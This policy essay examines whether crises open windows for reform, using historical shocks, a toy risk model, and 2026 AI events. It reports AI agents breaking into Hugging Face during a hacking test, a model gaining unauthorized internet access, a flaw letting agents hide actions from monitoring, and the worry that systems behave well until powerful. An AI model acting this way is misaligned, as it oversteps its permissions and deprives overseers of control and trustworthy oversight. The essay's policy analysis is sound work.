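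The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, states adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency could move this fast partly because it had already published guidelines on both subjects. States did not adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994. Reporting an accident to other countries is a much smaller concession for a government than letting them judge how it runs its power plants.

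Operation Warp Speed began on May 15, 2020, three and a half months after the US government declared Covid-19 a public health emergency. Regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccine in December. Researchers had already spent years studying mRNA and the spike protein of related coronaviruses, so the field was ready to use the program's money. Deciding in January to build factories before the trials finished might have saved more time, but few politicians would have defended such a gamble before the disease had spread.

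These measures either required little of the states involved or funded work that specialists had already begun, and none resembles deep disarmament. They are therefore good evidence that a crisis can get parts of the political route adopted, but much weaker evidence that it could do so for the whole program.

### Shocks that produced little

Other shocks did little to change what was politically possible because governments concealed them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The leak might have led to inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The duty officer correctly judged that it was an error, and the public heard nothing about it until the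 1990s.

Reform can also fail after a well-publicized crisis, even when a proposal is ready, if the political conditions are missing. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at an American school in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans favored wider background checks on gun buyers. A bill to require them won 54 votes in the Senate the next April but needed 60. Congress passed no major gun safety law until June 2022, after another school massacre.

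Growing concern about AI in 2023 also created an opening for legislation, and Senate leader Chuck Schumer held nine private forums with executives and other experts. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, say that the resulting report emphasized funding and said little about safeguards, and that several bills with bipartisan support then failed. They partly blame the secrecy, because neither the press nor the public could follow the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, the bills could have failed without anyone rejecting safeguards outright.

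### A model of waiting for a crisis

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much windows could matter. Suppose serious crises arrive at random, on average once every ten years, and 40 percent of them lead governments to adopt the political program from the worked example. The average rate of adoption is then 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04 a year. The chance of adoption within *T* years is 1 − e^(−0.04*T*), which for ten years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 percent.

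That is well above the earlier break-even point of 19 percent for trying politics with AI in reserve, and just below the 35 percent needed for politics alone. Adoption partway through the decade protects people for slightly less time than adoption at the start, but this raises the 19 percent figure only to about 20 percent.

The result depends heavily on how many crises lead to adoption.

| Crises that lead to adoption | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
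|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 40% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 60% | 26% | 45% | 70% |

Over ten years, the first row is below both break-even points and the last row is above both. Supporters of biodefense cannot choose when a crisis comes, but they can affect whether a good bill is ready. In the model, preparation that raises the share from 20 to 60 percent could therefore reverse the conclusion, even though the program might still look hopeless in every year without a crisis.

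The 35 percent figure is also based on a single chance at political adoption. If people keep trying all century at the model's middle rate, the average wait for adoption is 25 years and the total existential risk is about 5.5 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for building AI immediately. That assumes the program lasts once governments adopt it. Treaties often expire and preparedness funding falls after a crisis, so the actual risk would be higher than 5.5 percent.

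The 40 percent figure may also be too high. People remember the Cuban Missile Crisis partly because agreements followed it, so a count of famous cases will miss many shocks that had no such result. The model also treats crises as independent, although one outbreak may leave voters too tired or too indebted to pay for protection against the next.

### The AI shock of 2026

Events in 2026 test how governments and companies respond to a shock involving AI. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The attack was sudden and public, and it suggested that worse harm was possible, as Birkland's account requires.

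Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems. But it covers only systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured testing. It might not have covered the breach that led to it, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

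Companies could act without waiting for Congress. OpenAI paused some training in August, then paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access in September. It resumed on October 1 after blocking internet access and setting teams of agents to attack its own defenses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Later that month, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

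On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that, but neither commitment included slowing down. Kuran's account may help explain why the rivals agreed so quickly, since each might have wanted restraint while doubting that the other did.

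Senators were meanwhile drafting a stronger measure that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws on AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the November elections was essentially gone. By the end of September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the elections, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

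The White House chose a voluntary accord instead. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page document, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarizes. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behavior, set up internal teams to check that monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a committee of independent directors review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

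A few days earlier, the United States and China had announced a dialogue on advanced AI, which would meet by November according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as agreeing to exchange views on risks and benefits and to establish a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments agreed to this about eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack, compared with eight months for the nuclear hotline. However, the 2026 statements only promised a channel, whereas the 1963 hotline agreement specified the equipment and cable routes, and the link was working by the end of August.

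### Statements and binding change since October

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI talks there would cover testing practices, human control and alerts about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he said both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach.

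The accord has become more specific. In early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have their board committees meet by that January date. Outsiders can now see whether a company misses a deadline, though missing one carries no legal penalty.

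The elections changed more. Democrats won the Senate by 56 to 44 and at least 259 seats in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers. Some of these voters may have cared about electricity bills rather than catastrophic accidents, so the results are better evidence of general distrust than of support for any safety rule.

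Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills in early December. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and unlike the September draft, none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest and the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. But apart from emergency orders to halt a system, most of it would take effect only after 18 months. That delay may win votes, as with a sunrise law, but Hashim and colleagues think it is far too long given the speed of AI progress.

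| Response | When | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | July | None unless enacted | In committee in late November |
| OpenAI's training pauses | August and September | Company decision | Ended |
| Evaluators inside companies | September | Company promise | Depends on the companies |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | September | Joint announcement | No treaty |
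| White House accord | September | Voluntary | Deadlines in December and January |
| Human control of major military operations | November | Spoken understanding | No written text |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Latest versions, November and December | None unless enacted | None passed |

Nearly five months after the attack, it had led to no new federal law on AI safety. Existing law still applied, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. But more had become politically possible. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Congress had made no major push for safeguards since 2023. Now Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped both parties could agree on catastrophic risk.

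In Kingdon's terms, the attack supplied a problem, the bills supply proposals, and the elections improved the political conditions, though perhaps not enough for the bills to become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican help, and Trump could veto whatever passes. He has said the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The new Democratic leaders also disagree about whether to create a special committee on AI, since existing committees want to keep control of the subject.

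### When a crisis makes the race worse

The same shock can lead to restraint or to competition. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet Union signed the test ban but also expanded its force of long-range missiles from a few dozen to more than 1,000 by 1970, partly so that it would never have to back down again.

An AI accident could have a similar effect if officials see the danger as a rival's AI rather than AI in general. Bessent argued that the best defense against Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American companies to keep their lead. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a binding rule limiting China's remote access to advanced chips. Eighteen days earlier, The New York Times had reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of a major Nvidia customer to be a Chinese agent. The report may not have caused the rule, and the department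 already had the power to regulate exports, whereas most of the safety measures need a new law. But a policy aimed at a rival was easier to adopt than one that would slow American companies.

Suppose that in the model 20 percent of crises set off a race that raises the risk from AI from 6 to 15 percent, and 40 percent still lead to adoption. Waiting ten years with AI in reserve then leaves a total risk of about 8.8 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for building AI at once. Without the dangerous crises, waiting would leave about 7.3 percent. So a defender of the AI route who expects crises to intensify rivalry can have a good reason not to wait. If preparation raised the share of crises that lead to adoption to 60 percent and cut the share that set off races to 10 percent, waiting would again be slightly better, at about 7.5 percent.

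Preparation for a crisis has to include an explanation of the danger as well as draft legislation. People who have heard only that China is the threat will probably interpret an accident that way within days. A plan for both countries to stop the same kind of AI training would give them another response to consider.

### Victims and second chances

Anyone who relies on a crisis to change politics is relying on an event that may kill people. Nearly 300,000 Americans had died of Covid-19 by the time regulators authorized the first vaccine. A forecaster can predict that deaths will lead a legislature to act without approving of them, but a campaigner who waits for those deaths before acting has failed the people who die. Gilabert's dynamic duties apply before the crisis. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that he expects fatal errors in military AI to recur until a catastrophe makes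 governments reconsider, and he advised doing the "homework before paying a terrible price."

Some policy windows open after events that do much less harm. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and officials can learn a great deal from a near miss if someone makes it public. Rules that require companies to report incidents would therefore help investigators and also turn private failures into possible focusing events. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, and a legislature could require that kind of disclosure.

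A crisis can lead to new policy only if people survive to adopt it. The worked example allows for this by assigning about one percentage point of existential risk to ten years of waiting. If there is one crisis a decade and all the risk comes from crises, roughly one crisis in 100 would leave no survivors. If the figure were one in 20, ten years of waiting would add about five percentage points of risk, more than any plausible gain from a window. Researchers can't tell from past crises which figure is right, because they can only study crises that humanity survived.

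A dangerous AI system might also not cause its first large disaster until it is too capable to stop. Any warning would then have to come from smaller accidents, which may be misleading if a system behaves well until it is powerful. This is a strong reason to seek rules while the known failures are still limited, like the Hugging Face attack.

### Calling AI necessary today

Anyone who claims that AI is necessary for protection against pandemics has to estimate how likely governments are to adopt enough biodefense at any time before advanced AI could help, including after an outbreak. Governments' recent record on biodefense gives some indication of what they will do in years without a crisis. Estimating what they would do in a crisis requires looking at what happened after earlier shocks and whether anyone has a proposal ready.

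Critics of the AI route cannot rest their case on the next crisis alone either. In the example, a one-in-three chance of adoption justifies waiting only if AI remains available, rivals also wait, and few crises lead to a race. The events of 2026 are also stronger evidence about rules for AI than about vaccines or warheads. If they eventually produce a strong safety law, that law could make the AI route less dangerous and a pause easier to enforce, and so reduce the downside of waiting to see whether governments fund biodefense.

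An AI developer has some influence over these chances. It can support safety rules and biodefense in ordinary years, report its own accidents promptly, and help prepare plans that a government could adopt in an emergency. A developer that does none of this and builds risky AI because politics looks hopeless in an ordinary year is ignoring its own ability to improve the chances.
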